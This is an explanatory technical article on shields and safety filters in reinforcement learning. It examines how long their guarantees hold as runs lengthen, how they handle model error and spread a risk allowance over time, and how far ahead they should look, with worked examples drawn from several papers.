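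A policy proved safe in advance may also lose its guarantee in a longer episode. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains neural network controllers and proves that they avoid unsafe states for a fixed number of steps, which the training method tries to maximize. The paper calls this guarantee clearly weaker than one based on an invariant set, but more practical, because it covered the whole episode in the paper's tests. If the controller runs for more steps than were verified, the proof does not apply to the extra ones.

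### Later tests

Few later experiments let a shielded controller run for longer than it did in training. More often, researchers change the conditions. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tests simulated walking robots on flat and uneven ground, with noise added to their actions and sudden pushes. As the noise became more frequent, the success rate of the unshielded policy fell sharply, especially on uneven ground, while the shielded versions held up better. These tests support Bastani's broader claim that a shield helps when conditions differ from those in training, but do not isolate the effect of longer episodes.

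Other experiments use long runs, but the controller is still learning during them. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses a version of MountainCar, a classic exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With a standard learning algorithm, 9 out of 30 training runs of 4,000 steps avoided unsafe steps entirely. With a shield, all 30 did, and the number of runs in which the car reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28. This is good evidence that a shield can work for thousands of steps, but much weaker evidence about what happens after training ends.

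### When a short episode favours taking risks

A shield can also do worse when the episode is too short. Carr, Junges and colleagues found this in a task called Refuel (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022). A rover has to cross a six-by-six grid from one corner to the opposite one, around an obstacle on the diagonal. Every move uses energy, and the battery holds at most eight units, so the rover may have to stop at recharging stations. It has only noisy information about its position and battery level, and its moves don't always have the intended effect. Reaching the far corner earns 10 points. A collision or an empty battery ends the episode without a penalty.

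Carr and colleagues computed their shield in advance. It keeps track of every state the rover might be in, and allows an action only if the rover is still certain to reach the goal safely eventually. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it could end up too far from a station. The rover may need several attempts before its moves turn out well enough to get it across.

In very short episodes, the shielded rover often had no time for another attempt, so the unshielded policy could earn more reward. The unshielded rover carried on at the risk of running out of energy, and in many cases it reached the goal in under 13 steps. The shielded rover's disadvantage faded in longer episodes because it had more chances of a lucky crossing.

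This fits the guarantee Carr and colleagues prove. As long as the policy keeps trying all the actions the shield allows, the rover reaches the goal with probability one, but the number of steps has no upper limit. Unlike Bastani, they varied the length of the training episodes, so their Refuel results don't show how a trained policy performs in episodes longer than those it trained on. The results do show that a comparison between shielded and unshielded policies can depend on the time limit.

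The scoring can also make it worthwhile for the rover to risk an empty battery. If the battery runs out, the rover loses only the reward it could still have earned in that episode, which is almost nothing when few steps remain and it can't reach the goal safely.

### How a small loss adds up

Suppose an unshielded policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a shield reduces this to 0.8, perhaps because the cart has to move more slowly. If $c$ is the loss per step, here 0.2, the total loss over $T$ steps is

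$$c \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t = c\,\frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

or simply $cT$ without discounting. The undiscounted loss is 40 over 200 steps and 200 over 1,000, which is five times as much. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 17.3 over 200 steps and 20.0 over 1,000, an increase of only about 15%, because the rewards after step 200 have so little weight.

The loss is 20% of the return in all four cases, so a large total loss on a long run doesn't mean that the shield has become more restrictive. The kind of return a researcher reports also matters. Bastani trained the policies with a discount factor of 0.99 but reported the distance travelled, which gives every step the same weight.

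### When the shielded controller overtakes

Now suppose that the unshielded policy has an accident with probability $p = 0.001$ at each step, and that an accident ends the run. The chance that it is still running is 82% after 200 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Its expected return without discounting is approximately

$$\frac{1 - (1 - p)^T}{p}$$

which is about 181 for 200 steps and 632 for 1,000. The shielded controller never has an accident, so it earns 160 and 800. The unshielded policy does better in the short run and the shielded controller in the long one. They break even at about 465 steps. If the risk per step is ten times smaller, the break-even point is about ten times later.

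This result depends on two choices that have nothing to do with the controllers:

| Expected return | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded, an accident ends the run | 181 | 632 |
| Unshielded, the run continues after an accident | 200 | 1,000 |
| Shielded | 160 | 800 |
| Unshielded, an accident ends the run, discount factor 0.99 | 81 | 91 |
| Shielded, discount factor 0.99 | 69 | 80 |

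If the run continues after an accident and the reward ignores the accident, the unshielded policy earns more reward than the shielded one at any episode length. This is why the learned policy on the cart and pole could earn a good reward with almost no safety. With a discount factor of 0.99, the unshielded policy stays ahead at any length even if an accident ends the run, because most accidents happen too late to affect the total much.

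In at least one large test, unshielded robot policies were more likely to violate safety rules on longer tasks. *SafeManip* (2026) monitors robot arms for violations such as unsafe contact. On the RoboCasa365 household tasks, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest. If the risk per step were constant, the longest tasks would have to be about seven times as long as the simplest to produce this increase. But longer tasks also involve different actions, such as handling food. On LIBERO, which has no long tasks, the share stayed below 11%. *SafeManip* therefore attributes the increase to the particular tasks and does not treat it as a general law.

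The risk may also change during a run. The cart-and-pole policy was safe for 200 steps and failed later. If a policy earns 1 per step and always has a run-ending accident at step 300, its return stops at 300, and a shielded controller earning 0.8 per step overtakes it after step 375.

The shielded controller's reward may not be constant either. Suppose the recovery policy stops working after step 200, and the shield then keeps the cart almost still, which earns only 0.1 per step. The controller remains perfectly safe, but its return over 1,000 steps is 240, far below the unshielded policy's expected return of 632 at a risk of 0.001 per step.

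## How long does the guarantee last when the model is wrong?

If the dynamics are random, or the shield has to learn them from data, the proof for an exact model no longer holds. Each step then has a small chance of leaving the recoverable states, and these chances add up over a long run.

If the chance of a failure is at most $\delta$ at each step, the chance of at least one failure in $T$ steps is at most $T\delta$. This rule, the union bound, holds even if failures tend to cluster. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound is 10% for 1,000 steps and reaches 100% at 10,000, where it gives no information. If the chance is exactly 0.0001 at each step and the steps are independent, the actual chances are 9.5% and 63%.

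### One wrong number

The car is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second. In the shield's model it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and it manages only 4.5. The shield calculates a stopping distance of 10 metres, but the real one is 11.1. The shield lets the car reach 10.5 metres from the wall before braking, so the car hits the wall at 2.3 metres per second.

The exact-model proof fails here because the backup policy's safe route existed only in the simulation. If the designer knows that the brakes never deliver less than 4.5, the shield can simulate with 4.5. The guarantee then holds again for an episode of any length $T$, although the shield is conservative on a dry road. The same approach works for other errors with a known limit, provided that the backup policy can also keep the system in its invariant set despite them.

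It is harder when the error has no limit, or when the limit is itself an estimate.

### Simulating many recoveries

Li and Bastani deal with random disturbances in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*. Their shield knows the average dynamics $f$, and the real system adds a random disturbance $w_t$ at every step:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t$$

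Because each simulation of the backup policy turns out differently, the shield simulates the recovery many times and draws a box around the simulated states at each future step. Together the boxes form a tube. The shield accepts the proposed action if the whole tube is safe and the last box lies inside the invariant set.

The backup policy has to keep this tube narrow. It uses the average dynamics to plan a route to a safe equilibrium, then solves a new control problem at every step to steer the system back towards it. A gust may push the system off course, but the next correction reduces the error before another gust adds to it.

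Statistical learning theory gives the number of simulations. Let $d$ be the number of state variables, $\epsilon$ the share of possible outcomes that a box may miss, and $\eta$ the chance that an unlucky set of simulations produces a box that misses more. The number of simulations $K$ must then satisfy

$$K \ge \frac{d \ln(2eK/d) + \ln(4/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

For four state variables, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.001$, this comes to about 630,000. The tube has $N + 1$ boxes, so the chance that a real recovery leaves it at some point is at most $(N+1)\epsilon$. With a recovery horizon of 20 steps, this bound is still 21%.

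The main theorem covers one step. If the current state is recoverable at the risk level $(N+1)\epsilon$, the next state is recoverable at the same level with probability at least $1 - 2(N+1)\eta$. This does not guarantee safety forever, and Li and Bastani explain that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions. At every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system out of the safe set, whatever the controller does. If that chance is always at least some $p > 0$, the probability of staying safe for $T$ steps is at most $(1-p)^T$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows.

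The tests used the cart and pole and two simulated particles that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The shield kept all three systems safe in every run, whereas a shield that ignored the disturbances was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone. On the hardest task, a particle that steers like a car, the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20%. A version with a linear backup controller was equally safe, but it intervened more often because it could recover from fewer states. It also reached the goal less often on the systems with nonlinear dynamics.

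The theorem explains little of these results. The disturbances never exceeded 0.01, so the argument against an unlimited guarantee did not apply to these tests. The shield also reused boxes from one fixed starting state to save time, and it relied on an invariant set estimated from samples. Li and Bastani acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. They used 1,500 simulations, for which the formula gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.16 per box, so the bound is useless even for a six-step recovery. They argue that the system is much safer than the bound suggests because the tube overestimates how far the system can stray. The tests fit this explanation, but 150 runs without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2% of such runs would fail.

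### A margin that grows with each predicted step

Simulating thousands of recoveries at every step is slow. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, avoid it with a method they call RAMPS, which learns a linear model of the system from data:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + c + w_t$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $c$ come from the data, and $w_t$ is the model's error. Few robots have linear dynamics, so in one version a neural network maps the state to a longer list of features whose dynamics are closer to linear. The shield assumes that no component of the error ever exceeds a limit $e$.

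Each safety rule has the form $h(s) \ge 0$, where $h$ measures the distance to a flat boundary, such as a maximum speed. For the predicted state $\hat{s}_j$ at each future step $j$ at which the chosen actions can already affect the rule, the shield requires

$$h(\hat{s}_j) \ge \lambda^j h(s_0) + E_j, \qquad E_j = e \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \lVert p^\top A^k \rVert_1$$

The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the system may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance per step. The term $E_j$ is the margin for model error. The vector $p$ describes the direction of the boundary, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Control engineers call using such a margin "constraint tightening".

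A car's model might predict in steps of a tenth of a second, with an error of up to 1 centimetre in position and 1 centimetre per second in speed at each step. The margin in position would then be 1 centimetre for a prediction one step ahead, 6 centimetres for five steps, 14.5 centimetres for ten and about 1.7 metres for fifty. The margin grows faster than the number of steps because an early error in speed keeps moving the car away from its predicted position.

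All these conditions are linear in the planned actions, so finding the safe action closest to the proposed one is a quadratic program. Solving it took less than half a millisecond on average in the tests. RAMPS looks at most five steps ahead and uses the longest horizon for which it finds a solution. If it finds none, a backup policy acts.

### Why the bound runs out after 55 steps

The guarantee depends on the error limit $e$, which Ambadkar and colleagues estimate from data that they did not use to fit the model. They take the errors on $M$ validation samples and set $e$ so that a share $q$ of them lies below it. With $q = 0.99$, $e$ is the 99th percentile. They prove that the next error exceeds $e$ with a probability of at most

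$$\delta = 1 - q + \frac{1}{(2M)^{1/3}} + \frac{1}{4 \cdot 2^{1/3} M^{2/3}}$$

and that the system therefore stays safe for $T$ steps with a probability of at least $1 - T\delta$, as long as the quadratic program has a solution at every step.

With a million samples and the 99th percentile, the three parts of the formula are 0.01, 0.0079 and 0.00002, so $\delta$ is about 0.018. The bound falls below zero after 55 steps, which is less than six seconds at ten steps a second.

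| Validation samples | $\delta$ at the 99th percentile | Longest run with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 21 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 55 steps |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 99 steps |

Setting $e$ to a higher percentile of the sampled errors makes the bound last longer, but not long enough. Even if $e$ is the largest error in a million samples, the bound lasts only 125 steps. Under the formula, 95% safety over 1,000 steps requires about four trillion samples.

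This bound describes the worst case. Over 1,000 steps, about ten errors will exceed the 99th percentile, so the assumption behind the proof will almost certainly fail at some point. But a large error causes an accident only if it pushes the system towards a boundary that is already close. The margin $E_j$ also assumes that all earlier errors pointed in the worst direction, while the shield measures the real state again after every step. In the experiments, removing this margin led to continuous violations whatever the other settings. With it, RAMPS had far fewer violations during training than most competing methods, though not zero. The formula therefore greatly understates how long the shield works, but none of this evidence gives a better figure.

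The formula also assumes that errors during a run come from the same distribution as the validation errors, but a policy that is still learning may take the robot into states where the model is worse. The proof further assumes that the quadratic program has a solution at every step. The predictive safety filter ensures this by shifting the previous plan, which works because that plan ends in an invariant set. A RAMPS plan does not have to end in one, so the same argument does not apply. Ambadkar and colleagues regard such an assumption as standard and hard to avoid with a learned model, and they report that the program had a solution in over 98% of steps.

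That figure is less reassuring for long runs. If 1% of steps had no solution and those steps were scattered at random, only 37% of 100-step runs would have a solution at every step. In practice, the unsolvable steps probably cluster in a few difficult situations, so more runs would avoid them, but a guarantee would be most useful in those situations. On the pendulum and the simulated humanoid, the program always had a solution.

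### Spreading a risk allowance over time

A designer can fix the total risk and derive the risk allowed at each step, instead of estimating the risk per step and calculating how long the guarantee lasts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* gives each step a share $\epsilon_t$ of a total allowance $\epsilon$. The shield accepts the learned policy's action only if the backup policy could then return the system to the invariant set with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_t$.

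The method calculates this probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. The standard deviation is smaller where there are more data. The shield tracks the predicted state and its uncertainty through the $N$ steps of the recovery. At each step, it computes an ellipsoid that extends $z$ standard deviations from the prediction in every direction. Every ellipsoid must contain only safe states, and the last must lie inside the invariant set. $z$ is calculated from the Gaussian distribution and is larger when the step's share of the risk is smaller.

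Suppose the total allowance is 5% and every step gets an equal share:

| Length of run | Share per step | Margin if errors are Gaussian | Margin if errors are heavy-tailed | Margin for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.05% | 3.3 | 6.1 | 45 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.005% | 3.9 | 11.0 | 141 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.0005% | 4.4 | 19.6 | 447 |

The margins are in standard deviations. If a car's predicted stopping point has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the shield must plan to stop the car 66 centimetres before the wall for a 100-step run, and 88 centimetres for a 10,000-step run. With Gaussian errors, a much longer guarantee therefore needs only a little more margin.

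The heavy-tailed column uses Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. With such errors, the car would have to stop 1.2 metres from the wall for the short run and 3.9 metres for the long one. The margins in the last column hold for any error distribution with the given average and standard deviation, but they are far too large to be practical.

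These margins cover one safety limit at one predicted step. Dividing a 0.005% share among two limits and 100 predicted steps would raise the Gaussian margin from 3.9 to about 5.0. The 2026 method instead applies the full share to each predicted state.

Checking the same probabilities by sampling would be much slower. A share of 0.01% requires about 46,000 simulated recoveries per check for 99% confidence, according to a formula the paper quotes from earlier work by Bastani and colleagues. A run ten times as long needs ten times as many per check. The Gaussian calculation takes the same time for any share, but its accuracy depends on the assumption about the tails.

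The 2026 paper tests that assumption by drawing 5,000 samples at each predicted step and comparing their distribution with a Gaussian. The samples for the cart and pole and the mountain car mostly passed. In the obstacle tasks, they were significantly lopsided at every step from about the twelfth onwards. With so many samples, a test can detect deviations too small to matter, and the approximate sampling method may have caused some of them. The tests also provide little evidence about the extremes, because on average only 0.5 of the 5,000 samples would fall beyond a one-in-10,000 limit.

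The experiments covered ten tasks, each with five training runs. The shielded system was safe in all of them by the end of training, though there were some violations early on, while the model was still inaccurate, as the theory allows. The guaranteed probabilities of safety were lower than these results. With a 0.01% chance of failure allowed at each step, the bound is 98% for a 200-step episode on the cart and pole and 90% for 1,000 steps of a simulated hopping robot. The robot was perfectly safe, but its invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step. It earned the reward for staying upright but did not hop forward.

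### A guarantee without an end date

An equal share per step requires a known episode length. For endless runs, the shares can shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, suggest the series

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}$$

which adds up to exactly $\epsilon$ over infinitely many steps. With an allowance of 5%, the first step may use 3%, more than half of the total. Step 1,000 may use only 0.000003%. If errors were Gaussian, this would correspond to a margin of 5.4 standard deviations at step 1,000 and 7.5 at step 1,000,000. The guarantee never expires, but the shield gets stricter for as long as the machine runs.

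This does not contradict Li and Bastani. The proof with Gaussian processes assumes that disturbances have a known limit and that the backup policy never leaves its invariant set. RECREG assumes that the backup policy, used alone from the start, could keep the total risk over all future time within $\epsilon$. If every step carried a fixed chance of disaster, neither assumption could hold, and no way of dividing the allowance would help.

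RECREG is a method for systems with a finite number of states and unknown dynamics. It trains two policies side by side, a reward policy and a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. The shield accepts a proposed action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below $\epsilon_t$, that step's share of the total allowed risk $\epsilon$. To prove that the total risk stays within $\epsilon$, Goodall and Belardinelli consider the last step $t$ at which the shield let the reward policy act. The backup policy is in control after that action, so the risk from step $t$ onwards is below $\epsilon_t$. The earlier steps add at most the sum of their own shares.

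The rules can depend on past events. In experiments with the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG includes progress on such a rule in the state, so breaking the rule means entering an unsafe state.

Equal shares are simple but wasteful. If a car spends 900 of its 1,000 steps on an empty road, it never uses 90% of its allowance. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore carry the unused part forward. They subtract only the immediate risk of each action and then adjust for the fact that the system has survived. For example, if 5% remains and an action has a 0.1% chance of an immediate violation, the new allowance is

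$$\frac{0.05 - 0.001}{1 - 0.001} \approx 4.9\%$$

Subtracting the entire future risk at every step would be wrong, because it would count the same danger repeatedly as the system approached it.

If the method has to learn the dynamics, small shares also require a lot of data. The number of times it must try each action in each state grows with $(H/\epsilon_t)^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps within which the danger of an unsafe action must show up. With equal shares, an episode ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many trials.

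In tests on grid worlds and similar small tasks, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost every case. Most exceptions were in the larger state spaces, where the estimates were less accurate. In Seaquest, it used a neural network model of the game and earned more reward than the other safe learning methods, with a low rate of violations. The formal guarantee would cover that version only if the learned model were accurate enough.

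### Storing the remaining risk in the state

A shield can avoid the union bound altogether if it knows the probabilities of a finite model. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first compute a number $\beta(s)$ for every state, which is the lowest possible probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$, or a slight overestimate of it. The shield then adds the remaining risk allowance $q$ to the state. When the learned policy chooses an action, it also chooses an allowance $q'(s')$ for every state that might come next, subject to two conditions:

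$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The left-hand condition ensures that the average allowance never increases, and the right-hand one ensures that each allowance is large enough for the state the system may reach.

Suppose a robot with an allowance of 5% can take a shortcut. It has a 90% chance of reaching a place from which it can stay safe forever, and a 10% chance of slipping onto a slope, where even the best policy has a 20% chance of falling off. The slope therefore needs an allowance of 20%, which takes $0.1 \times 20\% = 2\%$ out of the current 5% and leaves 3%. If the robot gets through, its new allowance is $3\% / 0.9 = 3.3\%$. If it slips, its allowance rises to 20%, because the shield already counted that risk when it accepted the shortcut.

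The probability of a violation over the whole run therefore never exceeds the initial allowance, however long the run lasts. If $\beta$ is exact, the shield also allows the best policy that respects the limit, so it is not conservative. In the tests, episodes lasted between 40 and 1,000 steps, and the largest task, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states even after leaving out the coins. The shielded policies stayed within the limit during and after training.

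Such a shield exists only if $\beta$ for the starting state is no larger than the allowance. If every step carried a fixed risk of disaster, $\beta$ would be 1 everywhere and no shield could meet an allowance below 1. The method works in models where the system can reach a state with little or no further risk, such as a goal that ends the task.

RECREG is simpler because its policy chooses only an action and not a set of allowances. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two methods on four tasks with known probabilities, and RECREG earned more reward on all of them, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. They attribute the difference to the 2025 shield's larger set of choices, which makes learning harder. A learning algorithm may not find the best safe policy, even though the shield guarantees that this policy remains available. Each method fell slightly short of the required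 safety probability on one task, by about as much as one would expect from chance.

### Learning the probabilities first

The 2025 shield needs the true probabilities, which are rarely available. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples and calculate a range for each. If a robot tries an action 100 times and never slips, the best single estimate of the risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. After 20,000 trials without a slip, it extends to only 0.018%. The ranges in the paper have to be wider, because they must all contain the true probabilities at the same time.

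The shield then plans as if the worst probabilities within these ranges applied at every step. The limit on the risk of the whole run holds if the true probabilities lie inside the ranges. In the experiments, the ranges contained the true probabilities with 95% confidence.

This confidence does not decline as the run gets longer, unlike the bound for RAMPS, where every step brings a new error that may exceed the limit. Here the unknown probabilities are fixed, so ranges that contain them at the first step still contain them at the millionth. The length of the run still matters, because small differences in probability can add up to a large difference in the risk of the whole run. The shield includes this effect in $\beta$ before the run begins, so it may be very conservative or may not exist.

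The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. When a shield existed, it met the limit but reduced reward, and the loss shrank with more samples. Shields based on single best estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required safety probability. A shield that treats its estimates as exact can therefore be unsafe even if its calculation is otherwise correct.

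All these calculations require a finite model small enough to solve in advance, which rules out cars in open traffic and most robots with many joints. Designers of such systems also have to consider what happens when a disturbance exceeds the margin.

### Finding the way back

After such a disturbance, the shield may find no safe plan. RAMPS then switches to its backup policy, without a guarantee. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive control barrier functions provide a guarantee for the recovery. A control barrier function, such as $h$ in RAMPS, is a function of the state that marks out a safe region and limits how the system may move relative to its boundary. The designer writes down a formula for $h$, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger use the smallest total violation in their softened version of the filter's problem. This violation is zero wherever a safe plan exists and positive elsewhere.

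Suppose a drone must stay within 2 metres of its planned route, and a gust pushes it 3 metres away. The total is then positive, and the drone returns to the permitted corridor as the controller reduces the total.

This does not make large disturbances rarer, so the probability of a first violation still grows with $T$. But the system now has a plan for recovering from a violation, so the time spent outside the limits becomes the relevant quantity over a long run. The proof that the drone returns assumes that the model is accurate during the recovery, so another strong gust can force it to start again. The method suits limits that a system can cross without lasting damage, such as a drone's distance from its route or the temperature of a room, but it does not help if the first violation is a crash.

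## How far ahead should a shield look?

How far ahead a shield should look depends on what it checks. Looking further ahead makes a shield more permissive if it checks whether the system can reach safety in time, but stricter if it checks only whether the system can avoid an accident for the next few steps.

*A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) argues that predicting further ahead can make a shield less conservative. Ju, Peters and Arenz reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that their shield became too cautious at the longest horizon they tried. These findings seem to conflict, possibly because they concern different checks.

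### Recovery checks and avoidance checks

A *recovery check*, as in model predictive shielding, accepts a state if the backup policy can safely reach the invariant set from it within $N$ steps. An *avoidance check* accepts a state if some sequence of actions keeps the system out of unsafe states for the next $H$ steps, regardless of what happens after that.

With an exact model, the effect of length takes one line to prove in each case:

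- A recovery that takes at most $N$ steps also takes at most $N+1$, so every state that passes the recovery check with $N$ steps also passes it with $N+1$.
- A plan that is safe for $H+1$ steps is also safe for the first $H$ of them, so every state that passes the avoidance check with $H+1$ steps also passes it with $H$.

Let $R_N$ and $A_H$ be the sets of states that pass the two checks, and let $V$ be the set of states from which some controller can keep the system safe forever. Then

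$$R_1 \subseteq R_2 \subseteq \dots \subseteq V \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_2 \subseteq A_1$$

All the recoverable states belong to $V$, because the system can stay in the invariant set forever once it gets there. Every state in $V$ passes the avoidance check, because a controller that can stay safe forever can also stay safe for $H$ steps. With a short horizon, the recovery check is therefore too strict and the avoidance check too permissive, and looking further ahead makes both more accurate.

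The recovery check may reject some states in $V$ however large $N$ is, because a backup policy that can only brake, for example, will fail in states where the agent has to swerve.

A longer horizon affects a predictive safety filter as it does a recovery check. If the filter's terminal set is invariant, the terminal controller can extend any plan of $N$ steps to $N+1$. *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* describes many methods based on control barrier functions as one-step versions of this planning. These methods require the next state to lie in a certified region, whereas a longer plan only has to end in one, so predicting further ahead can give the learned policy more freedom.

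### A speed limit on an empty road

At ten steps a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, each step of braking reduces the car's speed by 0.5 metres per second. With $N = 10$, the backup policy can stop the car only from speeds up to about 5 metres per second. The shield blocks any higher speed, even if the road is clear for a kilometre.

The table compares this with an avoidance check of the same length, for a car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop.

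| Steps ahead | Top speed with a recovery check | Closest position to the wall that an avoidance check accepts | Speed of impact if the car brakes fully from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 m/s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 20 | 10 m/s | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 30 | 15 m/s | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 40 | 20 m/s | 40 m | no impact |

On a ten-minute drive, the car covers at most 3 kilometres with a recovery horizon of $N = 10$ steps and 12 kilometres with $N = 40$. A short horizon reduces reward but not safety. On Bastani's cart and pole, for example, the cart stayed safe with $N = 0$ but barely moved. If the learned policy never drives faster than 20 metres per second, a horizon longer than 40 steps brings no further gain on this road.

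These results depend on an exact model. On a wet road, where the car brakes at only 4.5 metres per second squared, the real stopping distance is 0.28 metres longer than the shield predicts from 5 metres per second, and 4.4 metres longer from 20 metres per second. A longer recovery horizon allows higher speeds, at which the same model error adds more to the stopping distance.

A margin for error removes some of the freedom gained by looking further ahead. Bastani notes that when a proof assumes the worst case in a nonlinear system, the error compounds quickly and the proof can fail even though the system is safe.

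### When one step is too few

An avoidance check can be so short that the controller's action has no effect on the result. Ambadkar and colleagues, whose RAMPS shield predicts several steps ahead with a learned linear model, illustrate this with a pendulum that must not lean beyond a certain angle. Its angle $\theta$ and its rate of turn $\omega$ change as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta t\, \omega_t$$

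$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \frac{3 \Delta t}{m \ell^2}\, a_t + \frac{g \Delta t}{2 \ell} \sin \theta_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the motor's torque, $\Delta t$ the length of a step, $m$ the pendulum's mass, $\ell$ its length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The torque changes the next rate of turn, but the next angle depends only on the current angle and rate, so the torque first affects the angle two steps later.

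Suppose steps last 0.05 seconds, the limit is 0.3 radians, and the pendulum is swinging outwards at 1 radian per second. At 0.21 radians, a one-step check predicts an angle of 0.26 for every torque and accepts them all. One step later, it predicts 0.31 for every torque and rejects them all, so the shield has no safe action left.

A two-step check can distinguish between torques but may still be too short. Assume that the pendulum weighs 1 kilogram and is 1 metre long, the motor delivers at most 2 newton-metres, and gravity is negligible. The motor can then slow the pendulum by 0.3 radians per second in each step. Under full braking from 0.21 radians, the next three angles are 0.26, 0.295 and 0.315. The two-step check accepts this position although the pendulum is certain to cross the limit at the third step. At this speed, the pendulum can stop in time only from 0.19 radians or less, and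 a check needs four steps to confirm that it will stop.

In control engineering, a safety rule's *relative degree* is the number of steps before an action can affect the rule. RAMPS always looks at least that far ahead. It also limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, so it would brake the pendulum earlier than the simple check in this example.

RAMPS looks for the longest horizon, between this minimum and a maximum of five steps, at which its optimisation problem has a solution. It can use a binary search because any solution for five steps contains one for four. But a shorter avoidance check is more permissive, so RAMPS loosens its check in the states where it can't find a longer safe plan. This does no harm if the longer problem failed only because the margins for model error had grown too large. But if a violation is unavoidable within five steps, a shorter horizon only hides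 it. By contrast, when the predictive safety filter shortens its plan, the plan still ends in a safe set.

Ambadkar and colleagues also varied the horizon while keeping the other components fixed. They concluded that the horizon must be long enough for the actions to affect the safety rule but short enough to keep model errors from compounding.

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) describes a similar restriction in SPICE, an earlier shield that approximates the dynamics with a linear model around the current state. The approximation is accurate only near that state, which limits how far ahead SPICE can look.

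Such systems can look equally far ahead and still differ in how many safety violations they allow. Ambadkar and colleagues gave SPICE the same type of learned model as RAMPS and the same maximum look-ahead of five steps. During training on a simulated hopping robot, SPICE averaged 459 violations and RAMPS averaged 172. On a running robot, the figures were 169 and 26. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the way RAMPS allows for model error.

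### Half a second for a walking robot

Ju, Peters and Arenz tested avoidance checks of different lengths on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Their shield uses a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the probability that the robot will go the next $H$ steps without a failure such as a fall. The network learns from recorded runs, with each step labeled by whether a failure followed within $H$ steps. At each step, the shield makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps this estimate from dropping too quickly.

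The robot trained on flat ground. Ju, Peters and Arenz then compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, which are 0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second at 50 steps a second. They tested each horizon on both flat and uneven ground, with either noisy actions or pushes twice as strong as before.

The shield made the robot more robust at every horizon, but a horizon of 25 steps worked best overall. With $H = 1$, the shield didn't look far enough ahead, and the success rate fell as disturbances became more frequent. With $H = 50$, the shield was often too cautious. The robot earned less reward than with $H = 25$, and under some conditions it also succeeded less often.

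Ju and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of training. It is harder to connect a fall with something that happened 50 steps earlier, and the labels are noisier. A critic with a long horizon is also more likely to overfit to peculiarities of the training conditions. It overestimates the danger on unfamiliar ground, and the shield intervenes so often that it can disrupt the robot's walking. The training method already accounts for the uncertainty of distant failures by reducing their weight by 5% per step, so a failure 50 steps away counts for only 8% as much as an immediate one.

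Even a perfect critic would probably give a good position a lower score over a longer horizon, which would make a fixed safety threshold harder to meet. If the robot had a 1% chance of falling at every step, its chance of staying up would be 78% over 25 steps and 61% over 50. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the problems with training.

This shield has no formal guarantee, because it isn't based on an invariant set and the critic can be wrong. The shield combines five critics and relaxes its safety condition more when they disagree. In a test with pushes, the critic classified unsafe episodes as safe 8% of the time on flat ground and 18% of the time on uneven ground.

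The critic warned of failures an average of 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground. SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls, gave 12 and 17 steps of warning in the same test. When SafeFall's predictor replaced the critic, the shield handled errors in the actions about equally well but handled pushes less well. Earlier warning therefore seems to help, although the two predictors also differ in other ways.

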